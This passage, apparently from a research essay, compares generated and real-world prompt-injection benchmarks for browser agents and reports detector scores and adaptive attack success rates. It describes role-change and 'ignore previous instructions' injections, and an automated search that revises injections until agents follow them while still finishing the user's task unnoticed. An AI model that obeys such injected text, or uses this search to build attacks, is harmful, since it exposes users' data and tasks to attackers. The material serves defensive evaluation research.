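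The malware result is the most worrying for developers who train on synthetic attacks. The model could have learned from thousands more examples and remained almost as vulnerable as before. Testing it on more examples from the same generators would not have revealed this, because those examples never reached the region where the realistic attacks lay. Dyrmishi's comparison could reveal such a gap before a developer pays for a large training set, but it needs at least a small set of realistic attacks.

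## What attacks collected in the wild look like

Until recently, researchers who generated attacks on AI agents had few real ones to compare them with. In 2026, two teams published large collections of prompt injections from live webpages. Most of these injections are blunt, and most fall into a few types. But the collections differ on basic points, such as whether attackers hide their text from human readers, and each contains only attacks that a filter detected.

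### Two ways of finding attacks

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) is a natural baseline. Its benchmark contains 14,719 generated webpages built around text from real websites, with attacks inserted into about half of them. The eleven attack types have nearly equal weight, each making up between 8% and 10% of the attacks in the test set.

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues extended this benchmark with observed attacks to create BrowseSafe++. It contains 38,675 pairs of pages, each with an attacked page and a clean copy. The injections in 32,187 pairs come from live webpages, and those in the other 6,488 come from BrowseSafe. The table shows how many pages remained after each selection step.

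| Step | Pages from live websites | Pages from BrowseSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Collect candidates | 1,152,315 | 7,297 |
| Remove duplicates | 1,092,957 | |
| Keep pages with at least four of six votes for an injection | 58,036 | 7,297 |
| Rewrite the page to remove private details | 48,092 | 6,854 |
| Check every format of the page | 33,561 | 6,503 |
| Make final checks | 32,187 | 6,488 |

About 603,000 of the candidates came from a classifier built into a browser agent. The rest matched at least one of 25 text patterns, and the researchers sampled up to 3,000 of these matches a day.

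The format check removed 30% of the live pages that reached it, but only 5% of the BrowseSafe pages. To pass, an injection had to appear in the HTML, in two simplified text versions and in a screenshot. Text that a site hides from human readers does not normally appear in a screenshot, so the check probably removed many hidden injections. When an injection failed, the researchers moved it elsewhere on the page and tried again, so the placements in BrowseSafe++ are not always the ones attackers chose.

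In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of webpages, for 3,963 phrases typical of known injections. The search covered 1.2 billion web addresses and produced 27,860 matches. Many were tutorials or articles about prompt injection, so the researchers reviewed the matches using rules and manual inspection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They also used two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387.

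Google also scanned Common Crawl for known patterns, leaving social media for a separate study. It had the same problem with educational material and, according to SecurityWeek, used Gemini and human reviewers to remove the false positives. The remaining matches included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search engine optimization, harmless guidance and some malicious attacks. Most came from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or joking, and Google did not find the advanced methods described in recent research.

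### Blunt attacks, and many that aren't quite attacks

The table compares the generated attacks in BrowseSafe's test set with the two newer collections. The figures for BrowseSafe++ include the injections taken from BrowseSafe, which make up 17% of the total.

| | BrowseSafe | BrowseSafe++ | Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common type (for the crawl, template) | 10% | 25% | 23% |
| Explicit wording | 60% | 96% | 99% override the task directly |
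| Hidden from human readers | 43% | 6% | 88% |
| Aimed at stealing data | Nearly all | 18% | Under 0.1% |

The four most common of the 24 attack types in BrowseSafe++ account for 71% of its injections. In the most common type, with 9,672 injections, the attacker tries to give the agent a new role. Only 17 injections use encoding to disguise their text. A generator that covered every type equally would produce as many encoded injections as role-changing ones. Equal coverage of the PIAtlas taxonomy would also produce many obfuscated attacks, because 29 of its 132 sub-techniques are forms of obfuscation.

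The crawl is just as concentrated. Its 15,387 injections follow 363 templates, and 54 of those templates account for 95% of the injections. The most common template, a request for random numbers, occurs 3,504 times.

The goals differ too. Zhang and colleagues note that nearly all the attacks in BrowseSafe are attempts to extract data in some form. BrowseSafe++ has 6,887 injections with that goal, barely more than the 6,488 injections it took from BrowseSafe, so few of the observed injections probably have it. Only 13 injections in the crawl do. Far more try to disrupt the AI system (8,894), protect the site's data from reuse (4,093) or expose automated visitors (3,096). Some have more than one of these goals.

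Many people who write the attacks found in the wild are defending their own websites. Whether a detector should flag a notice telling AI systems not to train on a page depends on what the detector is for. Counting such notices as attacks in a test will change the detector's measured recall.

Generated and observed attacks also appear on different kinds of pages. News sites and blogs account for 36% of the live pages in BrowseSafe++ but 5% of the pages from BrowseSafe, while email accounts for 2% of the live pages and 11% of those from BrowseSafe. BrowseSafe includes attacks in languages other than English, meant to evade detectors trained mostly on English. In BrowseSafe++, the injection and the page share no language in 24.4% of pairs, but usually because someone put an English injection on a page in another language.

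Some of the apparent differences come from labeling. BrowseSafe's test set alone contains 386 attacks with a "stealth" style, which resemble ordinary text, so the full benchmark should have about 1,500 stealth attacks. BrowseSafe++ left out only 809 of the 7,297 BrowseSafe attacks but has 398 stealth attacks in total, so many of the same injections must have received a different style label. The main contrast still holds, because even if every injection labeled indirect or stealth came from a live page, at least 95% of the observed injections would be explicit under the new labels. BrowseSafe's own mix is also partly accidental, because its generator produced fewer indirect and stealth attacks that passed quality checks.

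Most observed injections are also weak. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 distinct injections from their collection and asked 13 models to summarize four versions of each page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received only the page's plain text, which lacks the clues that an instruction was hidden. An archive keeps the attacks that worked best. Missing one of these is therefore more likely to cause harm than missing a typical injection from the crawl, but recall counts each as one miss.

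### Detector scores on the two benchmarks

If generated attacks predicted performance on observed ones, a detector should do about equally well on both. The table shows scores on HTML pages. Attacks make up half of each test set, so the missing recall and false-positive figures can be calculated from the published accuracy and precision.

| Detector | Test set | F1 | Recall | False-positive rate |
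|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe's trained detector | BrowseSafe | 90.4 | 84% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | BrowseSafe | 86.3 | 80% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | BrowseSafe | 85.5 | 79% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BrowseSafe | 81.0 | 87% | 27% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard (trained) | BrowseSafe++ | 98.3 | 98% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | BrowseSafe++ | 91.6 | 97% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | BrowseSafe++ | 89.3 | 98% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | BrowseSafe++ | 88.2 | 99% | 25% |
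| Claude Opus 5.5 | BrowseSafe++ | 86.5 | 80% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BrowseSafe++ | 73.9 | 98% | 67% |

On BrowseSafe, the better general-purpose models missed about a fifth of the attacks and flagged few clean pages. On BrowseSafe++, most of the newer models caught nearly every attack but flagged many clean pages. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model with scores on both. Its recall rose from 87% on BrowseSafe to 98% on BrowseSafe++, but its F1 fell by seven points because it flagged two thirds of the clean pages.

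The change in Haiku's results may have more to do with how readily it flags a page than with how well it recognizes attacks. If its levels of suspicion for attacked and clean pages followed two normal curves of equal width, the distance between the curves would be 1.7 standard deviations on BrowseSafe and 1.6 on BrowseSafe++, but the threshold for flagging a page would have moved much more.

A difference in the instructions could have affected Haiku's result. Chen and colleagues used the detection prompt exactly as *BrowseSafe* printed it, including an ellipsis where the printed version left out part of the text. If the original tests used the full prompt, Haiku had less guidance in the later test.

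The clean pages also differ. In BrowseSafe, they contain harmless elements that imitate the structure of an attack. In BrowseSafe++, they are copies of pages that a classifier or text pattern had marked as suspicious, with the injection removed. Such pages may be harder to recognize as harmless than ordinary ones, so a false-positive rate of 14% or 21% is not an estimate of the rate in everyday browsing.

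Three of the models also helped build the benchmark. GPT-5.5 supplied two of the six votes on whether a page contained an injection. If it labeled a page clean both times, the page could enter the benchmark only if all four votes from the other two voting models were for an injection. This probably raises GPT-5.5's measured recall. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the main model used to rewrite the pages, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked the results. Yet when given the detection prompt, Haiku flagged two thirds of the clean pages and Sonnet flagged a quarter.

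The most direct comparison would be between a detector's recall on the observed injections in BrowseSafe++ and its recall on the BrowseSafe injections in the same benchmark. Chen and colleagues know the source of every pair but do not report scores by source, and the overall scores leave a wide range of possibilities. GPT-6 Astra missed about 3.5% of the attacks. If BrowseSafe injections make up 17% of the test set, as they do of the whole benchmark, its recall could be anywhere from 79% to 100% on them and must be at least 95.8% on the observed injections.

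BrowseSafe-Guard has the best scores, but it was trained on other pairs from the same benchmark. Some pairs share an injection, and the published description of the split does not rule out the same injection appearing in both training and test data. Zhang and colleagues tested their trained detector on unfamiliar data. Its F1 was 0.905 on the ordinary test, but fell to 0.863 when they held out whole attack types and to 0.788 when they held out placements, such as HTML comments. On unseen websites, its F1 rose to 0.935. Covering more placements might therefore improve a test more than adding attack types would.

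Even BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate of 1.35% would be a problem if injections were as rare as in the crawl. With one attacked page in 124,000, BrowseSafe-Guard would raise about 1,700 false alarms for every attack it caught. The crawl missed some injections, and agents may visit riskier pages than Common Crawl does, so there could be considerably fewer false alarms per attack in practice.

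### Which real proportions to use

A tester who has a set of observed attacks can try to correct a defense's score on generated attacks by reweighting the attack types to match how often each was observed. Testers can use BrowseSafe and the newer collections to check how well this works.

Zhang and colleagues report the balanced accuracy of more than 20 detectors for each style and placement. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of clean pages that a detector does not flag. That share is the same for every style, so a one-point difference in balanced accuracy between styles means a two-point difference in recall.

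The detectors' average recall was 84.6% on explicit attacks and 75.3% on stealth attacks. If BrowseSafe had the same mix of styles as BrowseSafe++, average recall would be about 6 percentage points higher. The observed attacks would then seem easier to catch than the generated ones.

Placement leads to the opposite conclusion. The detectors' recall averaged about 90% on attacks in hidden parts of the page and 75% on attacks in visible text. BrowseSafe++ has far fewer hidden attacks, so matching its mix of placements would lower average recall by about 11 points. Matching the crawl's proportion of hidden attacks would raise it by about 13 points.

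These calculations use the same detectors and test results, but they disagree partly because style and placement are related. For example, an attack written to blend in with ordinary text is more likely to be in a visible paragraph than in an HTML comment. A tester would need the share of each combination of style and placement, and the recall for each, and would still have to choose between collections. The crawl includes thousands of injections in HTTP headers (the technical information a server sends with a page), which many agents never read.

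Common attack types can also be the ones that a detector handles worst. When Chen and colleagues converted pages from HTML to Markdown, recall fell by about 14 to 16 points for three attack types, including role manipulation, that together make up 44% of the benchmark. It fell by only 4 points for attacks that tell the agent to ignore its previous instructions. If the less common types also lost only about 4 points, an average that gave all 24 types equal weight would understate how much the conversion reduced recall on the benchmark's actual mix of attacks.

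### How the attacks change

Chen and colleagues recorded a date for each observed injection and counted the distinct combinations of attack type, placement and goal. The total grew from 202 in September 2025 to 614 a year later.

| Period | Distinct injections | New combinations | Injections per new combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,573 | 202 | 8 |
| October to December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 | 48 |
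| January to March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 | 102 |
| April to June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 | 103 |
| July to September 21, 2026 | 3,761 | 19 | 198 |

They take this as evidence that attacks keep diversifying, and point out that the number of injections collected did not rise steadily. But a running total of combinations can never fall, and sampling from an unchanging mixture would also keep turning up new rare combinations, more and more slowly, which is roughly the pattern in the table. Labeling errors could also add to the total. The 133 new combinations in 2026 came from 15,479 distinct injections, so in principle a labeling error rate below 1% could have produced them all.

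The 614 combinations are also just 24% of the 2,592 possible combinations of the listed types, placements and goals. Some of the rest may make no sense, and attackers may already be using some that nobody has found. A search that tried to cover every combination would weight them all equally.

The shift in proportions is better evidence of change. As role manipulation became more common, attacks with several stages fell from 28% of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 24% in the third quarter of 2026. Even this shift could partly reflect changes in the browser agent's classifier or in the pages its users visited.

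Piet and colleagues showed that changes of this kind in jailbreaks make a detector miss more attacks if nobody updates it. Researchers could run a comparable test with BrowseSafe++ by training a detector on injections from before a certain date and testing it on later ones. Chen and colleagues suggest this test but do not report running it.

Individual injections can stay online for a long time. Khodayari and colleagues checked archived copies of the pages they had found, and 66% of the pages with a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection at that time. This method misses injections that disappeared before October 2025. The researchers also found that about a third of the injections in ordinary HTML elements were gone by January 2026.

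These collections also do not establish whether attacks are becoming more common. Khodayari and colleagues cite Google's finding that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but note that Google did not estimate how common they were. In BrowseSafe++, the number of distinct injections fell by two thirds between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. That number depends on how many pages the agent read and how the researchers sampled them, so it does not contradict Google's result.

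Attackers may choose different techniques once they face a defense. Damianakis and Psounis examined LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people tried to get injections past a defended email assistant and could adapt their attacks to the results. The contestants favored ways of constructing attacks that are relatively rare in curated benchmarks. This suggests that neither a researcher's list nor a collection of mostly casual injections from the web is a good guide to what determined attackers will try. The contest doesn't show the mix of attacks a deployed system would face either, because contestants are not criminals and a few persistent people can submit thousands of variations. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and another contest achieved their goal.

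### Attacks that no filter caught

An injection entered BrowseSafe++ only if the agent's classifier flagged it or it matched one of the 25 patterns. At least two of the three models that voted on each page also had to recognize it. The benchmark therefore lacks any attack that fooled the classifier and matched none of the patterns, however often attackers used it. It may contain so few stealthy attacks because attackers seldom write them or because the filters seldom find them.

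This affects recall as follows. If the filters can find a share s of all attacks, then

recall on all attacks = s × recall on collected attacks + (1 − s) × recall on missed attacks.

Suppose the filters find 70% of attacks, and a new detector catches 97% of those but only 40% of the rest. Its recall is then 80% on all attacks but 97% when measured on the collection. A gap like this is likely because detectors tend to rely on similar clues. If the new detector was trained on the collection, it learned from attacks that the filters had already caught.

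The crawl is an extreme case because it found attacks by searching for 3,963 phrases, so a detector that searched for the same phrases would catch every attack in the collection. The choice of phrases also partly explains why 99% of the injections override the task directly, since many of the phrases do that. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their search misses disguised attacks, many attacks in other languages and injections that a site shows only to AI agents, and they present their count as a lower bound.

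The method ecologists use to estimate missing species gives a chance of about 0.9% that the next injection follows a new template, because 144 templates occur only once among the crawl's 15,387 injections. This low figure does not show that the collection is almost complete, because the estimate covers only injections that contain one of the phrases, and many of the injections are copies on the same website, not independent finds.

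Comparing what two filters find can help estimate how many attacks both missed. Suppose a classifier finds 800 attacks and a set of text patterns finds 500, including 400 that the classifier also found. The patterns found half of the attacks the classifier found. If they also found half of all attacks, there are 1,000 in total, and both filters missed 100. BrowseSafe++ used two filters, so its data could support this calculation if the number of matching pages its sampling left out were also known. The estimate would probably be too low, because both kinds of filter work best on explicit attacks and miss many of the same stealthy ones.

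The safest remedy is to examine pages chosen at random, whether or not a filter flagged them. At the rate found in the crawl, finding 100 injections this way would mean reading about 12.4 million pages. Checking that many pages with the cheapest frontier model for which Chen and colleagues give a price would cost about $235,000, and the sample would still lack the attacks that the model missed. It is more practical to sample heavily from pages that receive middling scores from the classifier and lightly from those it scores as safe, have people check them, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

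Collecting attacks with filters tends to raise measured recall, whereas keeping only the generated attacks that succeed tends to lower it. A detector's true recall may lie between its scores on the two kinds of collection, but it can also lie outside that range because both collections can lack the same attacks.

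## Adaptive tests that start from observed attacks

Most people who wrote the injections found on live webpages were not trying to beat a particular detector. If a detector starts blocking them, some will give up and others will rewrite their text, so installing the detector can change the mix of attacks it receives. Suppose 100 attackers each plant one injection, and a detector flags 95 of them. A test that replays these injections would show five getting through. But if 20 of the 95 blocked attackers try again with new wording, and the detector misses half of the new versions, a total of 15 attackers get through.

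Chen and colleagues measured how much difference rewriting can make. Their search, BrowseSafe-Adapt, revises injections from BrowseSafe++ until they work or the search runs out of attempts.

### How the search revises an injection

Each case consists of an attacked page, a user's task, an attacker's goal and one agent. An attempt goes as follows:

1. The program resets a sandbox containing the page and invented files, messages and private data. It then puts the injection on the page, using the original text on the first attempt.
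2. The agent carries out the user's task.
3. A verifier, whose criteria do not change during the search, checks the agent's answer, the state of the sandbox, or both. If the attack has achieved its goal, the search stops.
4. If not, the verifier identifies which parts of the goal the attack missed, and a language model called the critic reads the record of the run to work out why.
5. Another model uses this feedback to write a new version. It may change the wording, formatting or position of the injection, but not the user's task or the rest of the page.

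Revising only the latest version can produce many similar attacks, so the search keeps an archive, an idea from MAP-Elites. The archive groups attacks by strategy and by the part of the goal they failed to achieve. The search favors groups whose best attack has come closest to the goal, with a bonus for groups it has tried less often. Occasionally, it sets aside its recent attempts and restarts from the original injection and the best versions so far.

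These tests force diversity only to find a working attack. The final score counts tasks rather than attack types, so its weights depend on the sample of starting pages. This is closer to real use than an equal-weight archive, although a revised attack may no longer use the technique it started with. If the sample resembles the whole benchmark, about one in six of the starting injections came from BrowseSafe's generator rather than a live page.

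### Replayed and revised attacks

Chen and colleagues ran the search on 1,024 tasks against seven agents, with up to 64 attempts per task. The attack success rate (ASR) in the table is the share of tasks on which the attacker achieved their goal. An answer goal only requires the agent to tell the user something different, while a state goal requires a change in the sandbox.

| Agent | Original injection | Answer goals, within 64 attempts | State goals, within 64 attempts | All goals, within 64 attempts |
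|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 40.57% | 7.90% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 81.43% | 28.52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 86.00% | 59.45% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 96.86% | 83.51% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 98.00% | 82.13% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 96.86% | 90.03% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 97.00% | 91.41% | 95.41% |

Replaying the original injections makes all seven agents look safe and gives a misleading ranking of them. The original injections worked on 6 tasks against Kimi K2 and 21 against Sonnet 5. After revision, attacks worked on 977 tasks against Kimi K2 and 314 against Sonnet 5.

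Repetition could explain part of the increase, because an agent that ignores an injection once may follow it the next time. Chen and colleagues do not report a run that repeated the original text 64 times, but the effect of repetition can be bounded. If an injection works on a share p of tasks in one attempt, n independent attempts can break at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of them, a limit reached only if every task is equally easy to attack. That limit is about 32% for Kimi K2 and 27% for GPT-5.5, so most of the increase for these two must come from revision. For Flash-Lite the limit is 93%, which is too high to show whether the increase came from repetition or revision.

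The results also depend on the choice of tasks. Attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 314 tasks, and on 284 of those they also succeeded against all six other agents. Roughly 70% of the tasks had answer goals. With equal numbers of answer and state goals, Sonnet 5's ASR would have been about 24% instead of 31%.

### An agent with a detector in front of it

Chen and colleagues then repeated the test on Flash-Lite, using their trained detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, to screen each page before the agent read it. If the detector flagged a page, the software replaced it with a notice, and the agent continued the task.

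| | No detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, original injection | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| ASR within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| ASR within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| ASR within 64 attempts, state goals | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| Average attempts, counting failures as 64 | 9.73 | 16.98 |
| Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with their original injections, which would be its recall in a static test. It reduced ASR by about two thirds on the first attempt, a quarter within eight attempts and a tenth within 64. A developer who saw only the static result might reasonably expect the detector to stop nearly all attacks.

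Of the 862 successful attacks on the guarded agent, 848 were on pages that the detector let through. The other 14 succeeded even though the software blocked the page. In some of these, the attacker only wanted to disrupt the user's task, which blocking the page may accomplish.

The guarded ASR was still rising when the search ended. It went from 69.63% after 16 attempts to 84.18% after 64, so the later attempts broke almost half of the tasks that had survived the first 16. A longer search would probably have broken more.

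Users might not notice these attacks. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks with state goals, the agent also finished what the user had asked for.

The detector also flagged 6.93% of clean pages, and the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 6.6 percentage points. The 94.53% figure reflects neither effect. If one task in 1,000 met an attack and every attacker made 64 attempts, the agent would fail about 700 more ordinary tasks for each attack the detector prevented. If attackers stopped after eight attempts, it would fail about 360 more. That loss may still be acceptable when an attack could expose private data.

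### Other defenses against adaptive attackers

Many other defenses have done much worse once attackers adapted. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had an ASR near zero in their original evaluations. According to *AutoPI*, adaptive attacks raised the ASR above 90% for most of the twelve. The ASR reached at least 95% for Spotlighting and MELON, two of the defenses in the *ASPIRE* comparison.

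Google's work on Gemini shows that a defense can improve a lot and still be weak. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini with attacks that adapt to the model. One of these, TAP, generates candidate injections, discards those that fail and builds on the promising ones. SecurityWeek reports that TAP's success rate in an email scenario fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on synthetic injections. Adding a warning to the model worked better than the training alone.

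*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Fixed attacks that disguise their text hardly ever worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that the attacker kept revising. A static test with many varied, disguised prompts would therefore mostly cover attacks that these models already handle well.

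Adaptation does not always make a large difference. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the fixed template in *AutoPI* broke 4.1% of 97 scenarios, and the full search, with up to 529 attempts per scenario, broke 6.2%. Haiku 5.5 may be more robust, but the attacker was also a mid-sized open model, whereas BrowseSafe-Adapt used larger ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Adaptation multiplied the ASR by about 1.5 for Haiku 5.5, by 15 for Sonnet 5 and by 160 for Kimi K2, so a tester can't estimate the adaptive ASR by multiplying a static result by a standard factor.

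### Success by number of attempts

Some developers now report how the ASR grows with the number of attempts, as Anthropic does in the system card it published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The table adds figures for two older models, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat. The tests differ, so only the last three rows can be compared with each other.

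| Model | Attacks | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks from the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% (10), 63% (100) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% (200) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Attacks from a public competition | 0.5% | 5.5% (15) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Attacks from a public competition | 0.2% | 2.0% (15) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks from a public competition | 3.1% | 20.0% (15) |

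The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. Safeguards lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked, even without safeguards. The competition attacks are a fixed set, so the additional attempts in the last three rows use more attacks from that set rather than revised ones.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against adaptive attackers. These are the results with extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it acts:

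| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Attacks succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt in coding and computer use, but the risks differ. The coding successes were spread over a third of the scenarios, while all of the computer use successes, about 15, occurred in a single scenario. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, attacks would have succeeded in about two thirds of the scenarios in each setting. Estimating the risk from a persistent attacker therefore requires knowing how much the success rate varies between scenarios, as well as the overall rate per attempt.

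The coding attacker had trained on earlier models and Anthropic did not update it for Opus 5, so the test may understate what an attacker trained on Opus 5 could do. The result of zero in 129 with safeguards is encouraging, but it covers only ten attempts per scenario, and even for scenarios of this kind the true rate could be about 2%.

Static and adaptive tests can also rank models differently. On the competition attacks, Claude Mythos 5 had a lower attack success rate within 15 attempts than Sonnet 5 (2.6% compared with 5.9%). In the browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios against Mythos 5 and nine against Sonnet 5. The two tests differ in more than adaptation, so adaptation alone may not explain the reversal.

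### Which figure describes deployment

The guarded Flash-Lite agent's ASR is 1.37%, 60.35% or 84.18%, depending on how many times the attacker may try, so each figure applies to a different kind of attacker.

The lowest fits someone who puts an injection on a website and never checks whether it works. Such people seem to be common, since many pages in the crawl had carried an injection for at least a year.

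The highest result applies to an attacker with advantages that few people have. BrowseSafe-Adapt works on a known page and task, reads a record of what the agent did, and can reset everything after a failure. Anthropic calls its own threat model for adaptive tests "deliberately permissive" for similar reasons.

Real attackers also risk being caught. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 50% chance of being flagged, and never both. An attacker who can make 64 attempts regardless of flags succeeds at least once 96% of the time. If the operator shuts the attacker out after the first flag, the chance of ever succeeding falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50), or about 9%. None of the ASRs for BrowseSafe-Guard include the benefit of shutting attackers out, because the search has no penalty for a blocked page.

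However, attackers can often practice where the victim won't see them. Anyone can open an account with a public browser agent, build a test page and revise an injection there before putting it online. They still have to guess the victim's task, but many tasks, such as summarizing a page, are predictable. The provider might notice the practice runs.

A forecast therefore needs a mix of attackers as well as a mix of attack types. Suppose that 95% of attackers never revise their injection, 4% make up to eight attempts and 1% make up to 64. If each attacker targets one task and the rates from the test apply, the overall ASR is

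0.95 × 1.37% + 0.04 × 60.35% + 0.01 × 84.18% = 4.6%

with the detector, and 7.9% without it. The persistent 5% account for about 71% of the successes against the guarded agent. These shares are invented, and no collection of observed attacks supplies real ones, because a collection records the text of an attack but not how many versions its author tried first.

The software developer Simon Willison argues that in security, a filter that stops 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because an attacker only has to find one attack that works. This is a good reason not to rely on a detector alone to protect a bank account or private email. It is less convincing as a description of all attackers, since many never look for the remaining 1%. According to SecurityWeek, Google has a more modest goal and expects combined defenses to make attacks require more resources and push attackers toward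 methods that may be easier to detect. BrowseSafe-Guard raised the average number of attempts by about 75%, but an automated attacker may be able to make seven more attempts with little effort.

A successful adaptive attack proves that a defense can be beaten, even if few people ever try. Failing to find such an attack is much weaker evidence that the defense is secure, because a stronger attacker or a larger budget might still succeed.
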